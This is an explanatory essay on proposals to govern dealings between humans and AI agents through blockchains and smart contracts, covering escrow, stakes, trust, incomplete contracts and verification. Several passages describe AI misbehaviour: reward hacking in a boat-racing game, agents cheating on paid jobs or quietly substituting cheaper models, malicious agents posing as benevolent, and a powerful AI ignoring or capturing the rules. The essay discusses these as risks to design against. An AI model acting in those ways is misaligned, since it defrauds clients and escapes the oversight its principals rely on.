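# Blockchain as infrastructure for social contracts between humans and AI

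## The proposal and the technology it relies on

A blockchain, or ledger, is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by a fixed procedure. Most people know the technology from Bitcoin and other digital currencies. Since 2014 some writers have suggested that people and AI systems could also deal with each other through such a ledger, with programs on it setting the terms and moving the money. Supporters see this as the groundwork for a social contract between humans and machines. The term comes from political philosophy, where it means a real or hypothetical agreement meant to justify the rules a group lives under.

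Melanie Swan, a writer on philosophy and technology, made the proposal in a November 2014 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reprinted. She imagined a future population of ordinary humans, enhanced humans, human minds copied onto computers and several kinds of AI, all connected to communications networks. Any of them would need network services such as access to resources, proof of identity and economic exchange to pursue its goals. Swan reasoned that if the network provided these services only to participants with a good reputation, a malicious machine could not get its transactions through. She described this as a way to enforce "friendly AI", meaning machine intelligence that is good for humans.

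In *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence* (2015), a short essay answering the annual question of the website Edge, Swan argued that machines would think differently from humans and hold different values, partly because they have no evolutionary history of competing for mates, status and resources. Humans and machines could still deal with each other through a blockchain, she wrote, because neither side has to "know, trust, or understand the other entity, just the code".

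Swan also saw costs. Unlike a legal contract, which people can break and answer for later, a contract written in code cannot be breached, and it runs as written even when circumstances have changed. A perfect machine record also prevents forgetting, which is part of how human societies let people start afresh. She called blockchains "perhaps not a full answer" to the problem of enforcing friendly AI, and ranked them below a shared objective that humans and machines could both pursue, namely growth. Her later, longer article, *Blockchain Thinking* (2017), written for the magazine *Technology and Society*, gives the argument in four steps. She labelled it "highly-speculative" and set aside questions of feasibility.

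Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, reached a related idea in 2014 through law and engineering. His article *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, written for a newsletter of AI specialists, discusses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them when coded conditions are met. Nick Szabo had proposed self-enforcing digital contracts in 1993, before the infrastructure for them existed. Omohundro was concerned with compliance: self-driving cars have to obey the rules of the road, businesses that run themselves have to obey securities law, and automated markets have to levy the right taxes. He thought smart contracts were "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on such systems, but added that the field still needed many new insights. Ethereum, which he described as the most developed of the new smart contract systems,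 had not yet launched.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a historian pays an AI agent 50 dollars to compile the index of a book. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments, towards a goal with little step-by-step supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here perhaps a small firm that sells indexing. The payment goes through a smart contract on Ethereum, of the kind that Crapis, Lim and colleagues propose in *ERC-8183* (2026), a draft standard for hiring agents.

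Each side begins with a pair of keys. The private key is a long secret number. The public key is a number computed from the private key, and the owner can show it to anyone. The account's address is derived from the public key. The historian's wallet, the software that manages her keys, uses the private key to compute a signature for each payment order. Anyone can check the signature against her public key, but only the private key can produce it. Creating keys requires no licence or identity papers, which matters to supporters of the proposal. Xu argues in *The Agent Economy* (2026) that an AI agent cannot meet a bank's identity requirements but can have a blockchain account from the moment it starts running.

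Before paying, the historian registers the job with the contract. She enters the agent's address, a price, a deadline and the address of an evaluator, who will judge the work. She also allows the contract to withdraw 50 dollars from her account in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency. Then she signs the transaction that makes the payment. It contains the contract's address, an instruction to run its "fund" function, a limit on fees and a serial number that prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction twice.

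Her wallet sends the signed transaction to a computer on the network, and from there it spreads to the others and joins a pool of pending transactions. It waits in the pool until a validator, a computer (or its operator) that takes part in running the ledger, includes it in a block, which is a batch of transactions. This costs a fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of "gas", and the documentation page *Transactions* works through the simplest case, a plain transfer of ether, Ethereum's own currency. The transfer takes 21,000 units. At a price of 200 gwei per unit, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, the sender pays

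21,000 × 200 gwei = 4,200,000 gwei = 0.0042 ether.

In that example the network destroys 0.00399 ether of the fee and the validator keeps the remaining 0.00021 as a tip. A call to a smart contract generally takes more gas than a plain transfer. If the call uses up the sender's gas limit before it finishes, the network undoes its effects but the sender still loses the fee.

A valid signature proves that the historian authorised the payment but, as Omohundro explains, it cannot stop her from signing a second order that spends the same money elsewhere. A bank prevents this by keeping the only authoritative record. On a blockchain, the computers have to agree on which order came first, and they settle what the ledger says through a procedure called consensus. Giving each computer one vote would not work, because a dishonest operator could gain influence by setting up thousands of fake voters,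 which is known as a Sybil attack. The two main kinds of consensus guard against this by making influence expensive.

Bitcoin uses proof of work. Its validators, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block and earns bitcoins. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters that block's contents. Rewriting an old entry therefore means redoing the work for its block and every later one. To manipulate the ledger, a dishonest miner would have to match the computing effort of all the other miners combined.

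Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in 2022. A stake is assets that a party locks in a smart contract and loses if it is proven to have broken the terms. Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain servers, gives the minimum for an Ethereum validator as 32 ether. The network divides time into 12-second slots and assigns one validator to propose a block in each. Committees of other validators then vote for the block they consider correct. The committees are spread over 32 slots, about 6.4 minutes, because, as eth2book's *Technical Overview* points out, the network would otherwise have to carry every validator's vote at once. Signing a block takes hardly any computation, so the stake has to provide the deterrent. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks or votes loses part of its ether, a penalty that Ethereum's developers call slashing.

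Participants may also disagree about what the rules should be or about which history to accept. A fork is a change to a blockchain's rules or history that takes effect because enough participants adopt it. If the rest refuse to follow, the chain can split in two.

Once the historian's transaction is in a block, the validators run the contract's code on the same inputs and get the same result. The code moves her 50 dollars into escrow, where the contract holds the money and neither she nor the agent can take it at will. The agent compiles the index off-chain, meaning outside the blockchain. Anything the blockchain records or executes is on-chain. When the index is ready, the agent submits a 32-byte reference to it, such as a hash of the file, so the index itself need never appear on the ledger. Crapis and colleagues specify in full the rules for what can happen at each stage.

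| Stage | Who acts | Effect on the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client pays in | Moves into the contract |
| Open | The client cancels | Stays with the client |
| Funded | The agent submits its work | Stays in the contract |
| Funded | The evaluator rejects the job | Returns to the client |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves the work | Goes to the agent, less any platform fee |
| Submitted | The evaluator rejects the work | Returns to the client |
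| Funded or submitted, after the deadline | Anyone requests a refund | Returns to the client |

The client names the evaluator when she creates the job. She may name herself, a third party or a second smart contract that runs a check, such as verifying a mathematical proof. With an outside evaluator, she cannot withdraw the money on her own once she has paid it in, which protects an agent that has already started work. The deadline protects her if the agent never delivers. She also gets the money back if the agent delivers but the evaluator does not respond by the deadline, provided someone requests the refund.

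Many smart contracts depend on events outside the ledger, so they need an oracle, a service that reports off-chain facts to the contract. Omohundro gives the example of a farmer who insures against bad weather. Before the contract can pay out, something has to establish what the weather was and put it in a form that code can process. He expected AI systems to do much of this work, starting from raw sensor readings. In his account, contracts therefore constrain AI systems and also rely on them for facts.

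If the evaluator approves the index, the approval is also a signed transaction and goes through the same pool and consensus. Once it takes effect, the 50 dollars belong to the agent's address, though a reversal remains conceivable for a few minutes. Validators holding at least two thirds of the staked ether then vote for a checkpoint that covers the block, which makes the block "justified", and a further round of votes makes it "finalized". *Transactions* puts the cost of changing a finalized block at many billions of dollars.

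The agent can also spend money. It might need a commercial database of names, for example, to do the index properly. One way to pay is x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent requests the data, and the server returns a price and the long-dormant web code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation, which an intermediary called the facilitator relays to the blockchain, covering the gas fee. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) reports a demonstration in which a marketing agency asked an agent to prepare the launch campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments to two suppliers for social media research and eight images, within a budget the agency had approved.

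Current supporters differ on how much independence agents should have. Xu wants them to own assets and act as economic peers of humans, with identities that belong to no human operator. Gong, in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), keeps a human or an institution as the legal principal and asks how to widen the range of actions that people can safely delegate. The most independent form is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts and whose token holders usually steer it by voting. Omohundro thought that DAOs might one day trade, make decisions, and hire and fire contractors without human managers.

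### The five claims

Swan's and Omohundro's texts and the later restatements contain a fairly clear chain of reasoning, though neither Swan's four steps nor Omohundro's article covers the whole case. The full proposal depends on each of the following claims.

1. Parties need to understand the code, not each other. The historian does not have to know how the agent works or what it is ultimately after. She has to know what the contract will do with her 50 dollars. Xu puts the same point in terms of trust: two agents that know nothing of each other need to trust only the contract's code and the blockchain that executes it.

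2. The system can detect whether the parties met the terms. Swan's *Blockchain Thinking* relies here on the ledger as a permanent public record, which any person or program can inspect to see what an AI has done. Xu's example is a computing job. The agent that did the job submits a cryptographic proof of completion, the contract verifies the proof, and payment follows automatically. For a book index no such proof is available, and the answer has to come from an evaluator or an oracle.

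3. A reputation requirement draws good conduct from well-meaning and malicious agents alike. A machine needs transactions to achieve its goals. If the network executes them only for agents in good standing, and good standing comes only from good behaviour, then even a machine with bad intentions has reason to behave. Swan accepts that malicious agents may pose as benevolent ones. In her view this does no harm, because the pose itself obliges them to act well, and she compares them to sociopaths who lead productive lives in human society.

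4. Spreading power over many parties keeps any one machine from dominating. No single participant decides what goes into the ledger. A machine that wanted to take resources against the rules would have to gain control of a large share of the network's computing power or stake, and independent parties hold the rest. This is what Swan has in mind when she describes blockchains as "a system of checks and balances".

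5. The rules hold, because the code works, people can correct it by legitimate means, and no one captures it. Swan stresses permanence: an AI that runs under a smart contract will not change its behaviour later, since nobody can modify the contract once it is running. Yet she had also observed that such a contract carries on regardless when conditions change. People will sometimes need to amend the rules, and for the rules to keep their authority, the power to amend them must not fall to whichever party is strongest.

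The claims depend on one another. Understanding the code (claim 1) is of little use to the historian if the contract pays for an index that the agent never made, so she also needs claim 2. A contract covers only the conduct its drafters thought to specify, and reputation (claim 3) is supposed to deal with the rest. But reputation gives no protection against a machine powerful enough to ignore the network or take it over, which claim 4 addresses. The first four claims all assume that the rules stay in force, as claim 5 asserts.

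Much of the technology was in place by late 2026. CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* describes an experimental wallet that lets agents earn and spend a stablecoin. By default, the owner must approve every payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for on-chain registries that list agents and collect feedback from their clients. x402 is the most widely used of the new payment protocols. In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), Hodge counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025, of which $25.6 million appeared to be real commerce. AI agents seemed to account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that commerce.

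## Trust without understanding: what a smart contract can replace

In the historian's deal with the indexing agent, she promises 50 dollars and the agent promises an index. Once her money is in escrow, the smart contract can pay the agent automatically, because payment only means changing an entry on the ledger, but it cannot compile the index. Mik points out in *Smart Contracts* that such code executes rules on a blockchain and does not force or nudge anybody to obey them. Claim 1, that the parties need to understand the code but not each other, is therefore easier to defend for the payment than for the work. If the historian knows nothing about the agent, she needs some other reason to expect an index.

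### Trust, confidence and penalties

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, distinguish trust from confidence, which people conflate in everyday speech. Trust is a decision to rely on someone after considering the alternatives, knowing that the person could let you down. The buyer of a used car who takes the dealer's word makes this decision. Confidence is assurance that comes from experience or evidence of how a system works. Airline passengers usually have it because they know that planes very rarely crash, and they do not weigh the risk each time they board. People also assign blame differently when they are let down. The car buyer partly blames herself for trusting the dealer, while the passenger blames the airline or the safety system.

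Neither attitude quite describes the historian who expects an index from an unknown machine. De Filippi and her co-authors set aside a further possibility, which the economist Oliver Williamson called "calculativeness." People then act on calculations of self-interest, and trust plays almost no part in their dealings. The blockchain proposal needs something like this. The historian may expect the index because the agent would lose more by cheating than by working. She is then relying on a penalty, so she does not need a good opinion of the agent or long experience with it, but she does need to know what it stands to lose and how likely the loss is.

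Eenmaa-Dimitrieva and Schmidt-Kessen (2019) observe in *Smart Contracts* that courts and community norms let people trade with someone they barely know, because each side knows the other faces sanctions. A smart contract on a public blockchain offers a technical substitute, since neither party can alter the process halfway through. They call the result "no-party trust" and expect it to open up trade that would otherwise be too risky. The argument applies well to AI agents, because a client may not know who built an agent, where it runs or what its goals are, and she may have no court to turn to if it cheats her.

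A public program is unusually predictable for someone who can read its code. De Filippi and colleagues give the example of Bitcoin, whose rules at the time created 12.5 new bitcoins with each block, about every ten minutes, whatever any bank decided. Most people cannot read code, but they can still have confidence in a program. An airline passenger who does not understand the plane has confidence in it because of its safety record and because she trusts engineers and inspectors to have done their jobs. A historian who uses a smart contract without reading its code is in the same position.

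Her trust has therefore moved to other people. De Filippi and colleagues include validators, core developers, exchanges and wallet providers among them. None of them can change the ledger at will alone, but users have to trust them not to collude. Zou, Cheng and Soria Heredia, in *In Code(r) We Trust?*, put programmers first, since users depend on both the programmers' ability and their intentions. They also expect the spread of smart contracts to make ordinary people more dependent on experts who can explain what a transaction will do. Mik notes that even code that everyone can see and nobody can change may misstate what the parties agreed.

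Moving trust can nevertheless be useful. Suppose the historian hires twenty agents over a year through the same contract. She, or someone she trusts, has to examine one program instead of twenty machines, and thousands of other clients can share the work of examining it. A 200-line escrow program is also easier to understand than a large AI model. In their later article, *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025), de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers describe trust and confidence as partial substitutes, so that people who have little of one need more of the other. To be useful on that view, the contract only has to reduce the number of parties the historian must trust, which it does for the payment.

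### How large the stake has to be

The proposal relies on a penalty to get the work itself done, and arithmetic shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose a human pays an agent 100 for a task that costs the agent 60 in computing time and data. Before starting, the agent locks a stake *d* in the contract. If the agent delivers nothing, it saves the 60, but a check detects the breach with probability *q*. If it does, the human gets her 100 back and the agent loses its stake. Otherwise, the agent collects the 100 and recovers its stake.

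An honest agent earns 100 − 60 = 40. A cheating agent can expect to earn

(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × *d*.

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if 40 is no smaller than this amount, which gives

*d* ≥ 60/*q* − 100.

At *q* = 0.5 the smallest sufficient stake is 120 − 100 = 20. The 100 in escrow also works as a penalty, because an agent that fails the check does not receive it. If the check catches at least 60% of breaches, the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter a breach, and the agent needs no stake. As the detection rate falls below 60%, the required stake rises faster and faster. If the check catches only 5% of breaches, an agent has to lock 1,100 to earn 40.

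A breach may also bring in money from elsewhere. For example, the job may give the agent access to customer records, and a competitor would pay 10,000 for a copy. If the agent keeps that money even when the check catches the breach, the saving of 60 in the formula becomes a gain of 10,060.

| Chance of catching a breach (*q*) | Smallest stake | Smallest stake if a breach also earns 10,000 elsewhere |
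|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 16,667 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20,020 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 50,200 |
| 0.05 | 1,100 | 201,100 |

If a caught agent also had to give up the 10,000, the stake at *q* = 0.5 would fall to 10,020, still about a hundred times the price of the job. The contract's code doesn't include the competitor's offer, so someone has to estimate what the agent, or whoever controls it, could gain from a breach and set the stake accordingly. The human can do this without knowing how the agent reasons, but she needs to know what the job gives it access to and who would pay for that access.

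Raising the stake also increases what an honest agent can lose, because checks are sometimes wrong. Let *f* be the probability that an honest agent fails the check and loses both its payment and its stake. The smallest stake that deters a breach becomes 60/(*q* − *f*) − 100, because honest work no longer guarantees that the agent keeps its stake. An honest agent will also refuse a job on which it expects to lose money, which caps the stake at 40/*f* − 100. Suppose the check catches 20% of breaches. If it wrongly fails 5% of honest jobs, any stake from 300 to 700 works. If it wrongly fails 10%, deterrence requires a stake of at least 500, but an honest agent will not accept one above 300, so no stake works. In this example, the false alarm rate has to stay below 40% of the detection rate, and 40% is also the agent's profit margin.

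A smart contract can thus let the human trust an agent without understanding its character, provided that breaches can be detected well enough (the subject of claim 2) and that a breach leads to a loss the agent or its principal cares about.

### What a machine loses when it loses tokens

The formula assumes that an agent minds losing 20 as much as it values gaining 20. Human debtors generally do, but this is less obvious for machines. According to Xu, nobody can shame an agent, imprison it or fine it "in any meaningful way", and it has no drive of its own to survive or prosper, since its goals come from outside. Xu nevertheless makes the smart contract the only means of enforcement. A stake is a fine that the agent pays in advance and gets back for good conduct, so if fines don't deter a machine, it is hard to see why stakes would.

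The simplest answer is that the tokens belong to somebody else. If the indexing firm supplied the stake, the firm loses it, so it has reason to choose, test and supervise its agent carefully. The stake then works like a deposit between people, and nobody has to settle questions about the machine's motives. This answer fits Gong's version of the proposal, which keeps a legal principal behind every agent, but not the fully independent agents Xu has in mind or the machine populations Swan imagined.

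A developer could instead build an agent to value its own balance. The client would then have to know that the developer had done this well. Similar attempts have gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finishing the race. An agent that values tokens may likewise collect them in ways that have little to do with serving clients.

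A more general argument applies even to a machine that no one designed to care about money. Almost any open-ended goal is easier to pursue with more resources, so a machine with such a goal should want to keep its tokens, whatever the goal is. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it gives the stake some force even against a machine that thinks nothing like a human. But an agent that stops running once its only job is over has no later use for the stake, and an agent that fails because of a fault or an outsider's deception was not weighing gains against losses. In these cases the stake does not deter the agent, though it can still compensate the client if the contract pays it out to her.

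The size of the costs humans can impose on an AI also matters. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and an AI population bargaining over one unit of resources to find when humans would remain at least as well off as before AI existed. Humans have leverage if the AI needs what they supply, or if they can impose costs on it when bargaining fails. The model measures those costs as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. In the model, an AI that no longer needs humans and does not care about them will accept a division that leaves humans better off than before only if this fraction is larger than the share of resources they need to match their old standard of living.

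That share follows from Mohseni's formula for human welfare. If AI doubles what people can do with a given amount of resources, they need half of the resources to live as well as before. They would therefore have to be able to impose a loss on the AI of more than half of its maximum output. A locked stake is one way to do this, but a stake of fixed size shrinks relative to what the AI can produce as it becomes more capable. The 10,000 from the competitor is the same problem on a small scale. A stake of 20 deters an agent whose alternative is to save 60, but has almost no effect on one with much larger opportunities.

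### Incentives as a social contract

*Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) is the most explicit recent statement of the social contract idea. Its third author is an AI agent, a trading program that the other two credited as an experiment in working together. The paper presents Incentivized Symbiosis as "a social contract between humans and AI", with its rules and incentives encoded in blockchain technology. The contract would operate in Web3, which the paper uses to mean an internet built on blockchains, with no central operators.

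The framework has three tenets. First, people shape what agents can do and what they aim at, and agents in turn affect human decisions and norms. Second, trust depends on transparency, which the ledger provides through records that anyone can audit. Third, agents should keep adapting to what people need. To put this into practice, the article proposes tokens for both people and agents. An agent might earn them by verifying data for an oracle or managing an investment portfolio well, and a person by supplying good data or useful feedback. Non-transferable tokens would serve as credentials that give reliable people and agents access to more valuable tasks. Smart contracts would distribute the rewards.

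Chaffer and colleagues call this a theoretical framework and say that it needs real-world study to show whether it is useful to organisations. In their account, people respond to money, control over their data and a share in decisions. For agents, they point to reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens rewarded behaviour, and write of "incentives by design". But a reward in training is a number used to change the model, while a token paid into a deployed agent's wallet doesn't change the model unless a developer has connected the two. The framework is intended to guide developers, and it probably works best as advice to them.

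A system of rewards may not amount to a social contract, which has to justify its rules even to someone who would gain by breaking them. An incentive explains why a party complies today, but not whether the party had a say in the rules or could reasonably accept them. The first tenet makes justification harder because one side designs the other's goals. If people build an agent to want tokens and it then accepts tokens, its acceptance is little evidence that the terms are fair. Mutual benefit, the hope expressed in the article, would be a better basis for justification, but it depends on who gains and how much, and a system of rewards does not settle that.

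### When the human makes the promise

Agents also need a reason to rely on people. Escrow protects them from clients who take the work and never pay, unless the client has named herself as evaluator. She could then reject a good index, collect her refund and use the file anyway.

Requiring a stake from her would help. Suppose the parties add an appeal, which overturns a wrongful rejection with probability *r* and takes a stake *h* from her when it does. At the price in the earlier example, approving good work costs her 100, while rejecting it costs her *r* × (100 + *h*) on average. She has no reason to cheat if *h* is at least 100/*r* − 100, which is 100 when appeals succeed half the time and 400 when they succeed one time in five. The arithmetic is the same for a human and a machine, but the human case is easier because she certainly minds losing money.

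An agent has no legal standing to sue a client who refuses to pay, but a smart contract can handle payments of this kind by sending the money to whichever address its code specifies. The agent can use the money only if it controls the private key to that address. If the firm holds the key, the firm has in practice been paid. Chaffer and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip. These shield programs and keys from interference, even by the agent's creators, but the computer's owner can still switch it off.

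Larger promises are harder to put into code. People might promise an AI system that they will keep it running, leave its goals alone or give it a share of what it produces. Only the last is a transfer of assets. A contract could seize a stake posted by humans who broke their promise by shutting the system down, but it would need an oracle to report the shutdown, and the system would no longer be running to benefit from the penalty.

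Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found two relevant ideas in the economics of contracts. The first is renegotiation. If designers later discover that they gave a powerful AI the wrong goal, they may have to compensate it for accepting a new one, much as an employer pays an employee to give up an old contract, and the original terms will affect how much compensation it requires. The second comes from a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which a principal may have the formal right to overrule an agent but lack the information to use it. Staying uninformed makes her promise not to interfere credible. With AI, this would mean humans reassure a machine by giving up some of their ability to supervise it, which most people concerned with safety would consider a very large sacrifice.

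Recent work on dealings with AI combines law, software and social pressure. Mohseni reports that the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2026 for giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. They expect these legal rights to make repeated, mutually beneficial trade possible. The rights would also let an AI enforce promises that escrow cannot secure. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems, which may need nothing from humans and have no reason to fear them.

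Goldstein has also argued, in separate work that Mohseni cites, that commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI. One reason, from the theory of conflict, is that a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to, so the weakening party may prefer to act while it still can. If humans are the weakening party, a rising AI has grounds to doubt their promises too. A contract does not remove the problem if the stronger side can later ignore or replace the system that enforces it.

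Other researchers study promises between AI agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a game in which language models spend chips to move across tiles and can negotiate contracts before play begins. In some versions, a program enforces the agreed trades or sharing of points. In another, the contract stays in ordinary language, and a judge decides what it requires during play. Researchers can use this design to test whether the form of a commitment affects cooperation, apart from its terms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses commitment devices on a larger scale. For example, AI agents running companies might promise not to build systems above a certain capability without safeguards, as long as the others kept the same promise. Many existing commitment devices, such as legal contracts and public announcements, depend on action in the physical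 world or on social norms.

Making commitments more credible can also harm people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will follow through, and notes that threats can be credible in the same way as offers. An agent that could bind itself irrevocably would be better at extortion, and its commitments might leave nobody able to call a halt in a crisis. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that agents that cooperate well with each other may do so at the expense of people less able to use the same tools.

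### What the code leaves out

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows what counts as a breach, but contracts rarely specify this fully. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield begin from what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that states the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's, but is routinely impossible to write. The parties cannot foresee everything, and thinking through and drafting each case takes too much work. Whoever enforces the contract cannot establish some of the facts. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at 200 dollars omits obvious exceptions, since the buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane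 has destroyed the crop.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that neither party wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier research on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. A smart contract that counts only boxes would pay her and the robot the same. Rodrigues argues in *Law and the Blockchain* that smart contracts are as incomplete as any others, but lie outside the legal rules that normally fill the gaps.

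Precise measurement can even make matters worse. Economists have shown that strongly rewarding the easily measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. If the historian's contract paid by the number of entries, the agent would have reason to fill the index with useless ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pass on the economists' advice that it is sometimes better to leave an easily measured result out of the contract. This advice is hard to apply to smart contracts, because their conditions have to be things that code can check.

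Defenders can reply that an evaluator can judge what the contract's terms leave out, for example by refusing a padded index even though no term forbids padding. Economists already consider this a sensible way to write contracts, with a third party completing the terms if there is a dispute. The judge in the language-model game plays a similar role. An ordinary legal contract can also supplement the code, so that the historian can sue the indexing firm over anything the code missed. For a job worth 50 dollars, this combination may be enough.

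But this reply requires the historian to trust an evaluator or a court, and the code was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The agent also has to anticipate what an evaluator will consider reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could install the right norms in a machine, since they vary too much with the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, for example, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred to the patients. They think AI needs to be able to consult the norms around it, as people do. So although the human may not have to understand the agent, as claim 1 holds, the agent has to understand a good deal about humans.

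*All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) argues that a program's text does not determine what a computer will do with it, a difficulty that would remain even if the drafters had foreseen everything. Grimmelmann therefore rejects the claim, often made by supporters, that a program has one fixed meaning, unlike a legal contract, which means whatever a judge decides. The expression 3/2, for example, yields 1 in Python 2.7 and 1.5 in Python 3.7, because the language's maintainers changed the meaning of the slash. Each answer is unambiguous once someone has specified the version, but a community of programmers and users settled what each version means.

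The same holds for a blockchain, because it can fork. In 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, most Ethereum users adopted a change that returned the money, while a minority kept the old history. A contract written before the fork that referred to "the Ethereum blockchain" could afterwards have meant either of two ledgers. Grimmelmann writes that the meaning of ordinary words drifts slowly, while the meaning of smart contracts stays still for long periods and is then subject to "occasional earthquakes". To understand the code, a party also has to know something about the people who run it and what might make them change it.

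Smart contracts can still be useful on Grimmelmann's account. Legal contracts also depend on social agreement, and people have used them successfully for thousands of years. Within a given version of a language, a program is far more definite than ordinary prose, and writing one forces the parties to work out what they mean. The historian's payment will be over within days, so the chance that the program's meaning will change in the meantime is small. That risk matters more for a social contract, because an agreement meant to govern humans and machines for decades will almost certainly outlast the version of the software it was written in.

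People also use contracts for purposes that have little to do with enforcement. *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) describes three such practices. Parties sometimes include terms that they know no court would enforce. For example, some married couples sign clauses that impose a payment for infidelity, so that each spouse knows what the other expects. Parties also leave terms vague on purpose. When the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen in the early 1960s, he found that they left much of their dealings only loosely defined, which helped them adapt as circumstances changed. And people often choose not to enforce a clear term. A landlord may overlook a good tenant's late payment but keep the strict rule in the lease in case it is needed later.

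Smart contracts make that last practice difficult. Suppose the agent warns that the index will be two days late, and the historian is happy to wait. Anyone may request the refund once the deadline has passed, so a stranger could cancel the job before the evaluator approves it. Zou and colleagues point out that in long relationships, automatic performance also removes the parties' chance to show that they would have kept their word anyway, which is one of the ways trust grows.

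Part of the answer is technical, since programmers can write a contract that lets both sides extend a deadline. Levy herself accepts that automatic enforcement could help people kept out of court by cost or procedure, and that courts tend to favour parties with money and experience. A contract with a machine may also have fewer social purposes to serve. A client who buys one index from an agent she will never deal with again has no relationship to protect, and if Xu is right that nobody can shame an agent, a symbolic clause would have no effect on it. These are good arguments for using smart contracts for single jobs between strangers. But Swan and Chaffer envisage a long shared life in which humans and machines keep adjusting to each other, and that would be hard to sustain without the freedom to overlook a breach or leave a term open.

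## Checking that a machine did what it promised

A smart contract can pay an agent once a condition is met, but the code often cannot verify the condition by itself. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) treats this as the fundamental challenge for the technology. A ledger can show that someone entered a statement at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may have been false from the start. This is called the oracle problem. Claim 2, that the system can detect whether the parties met the terms, holds only as far as someone can solve this problem.

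Gans distinguishes the cost of monitoring, which is finding out whether the other party performed, from the cost of verification, which is convincing an outsider, such as a court, that it did. Verification requires "hard evidence", which can exist only if the performance took place. A blockchain can make monitoring cheaper, but Gans finds nothing in the technology itself that makes verification cheaper.

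His model shows why that matters. Suppose an agent spends 60 on a job and loses 130 if the client demands evidence and it has none. Producing the evidence costs *z*, and the client checks with probability *p*. Honest work then pays if

60 < *p* × (130 − *z*).

If evidence costs 10, the client has to check more than half of all jobs, and if it costs 70, even checking every job is not enough. The evidence also has to be held by someone with a reason to produce it. If only the client has the delivery receipt, and she must pay once she produces it, she gains by withholding it.

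Suppose a clinic hires an AI agent to write a safe leaflet for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Among other things, the leaflet has to warn patients about ibuprofen, because taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The clinic's pharmacist has tested several AI models, and the contract names the one she liked best. When the leaflet arrives, the clinic has to check three things: whether the agent it hired signed the file, whether the agent used the model named in the contract, and whether the leaflet is safe. People often call work "verified" when they have confirmed only one of these.

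### Signatures and repeat runs

The agent's signature on the leaflet takes almost no computation to make or check. It proves that someone with the agent's private key signed exactly this file. It identifies the agent as the signer only if nobody has stolen the key, since a thief's signature looks the same as the owner's.

A signature doesn't show where the text came from, since the agent could sign a leaflet it copied from a website. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) rejects signed receipts as evidence of which model ran, because the party that signs them is the one that might cheat. Song also lists ways for a provider to save money that a customer could hardly notice in the text: using a smaller model when its servers are busy, compressing the advertised model, cutting its reasoning short or reusing an answer to a similar request. The pharmacist's tests don't apply to a leaflet from a different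 model.

The most direct check is to run the model again. In an optimistic scheme, the contract accepts a result provisionally, and other parties can repeat the computation during a dispute period. If one of them shows that the result was wrong, the provider loses its stake. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, cites a demonstration on ordinary PCs using a language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The method shows that the output matches a repeat run, provided at least one honest party checks in time. It requires a second run and a delay before the payment is final.

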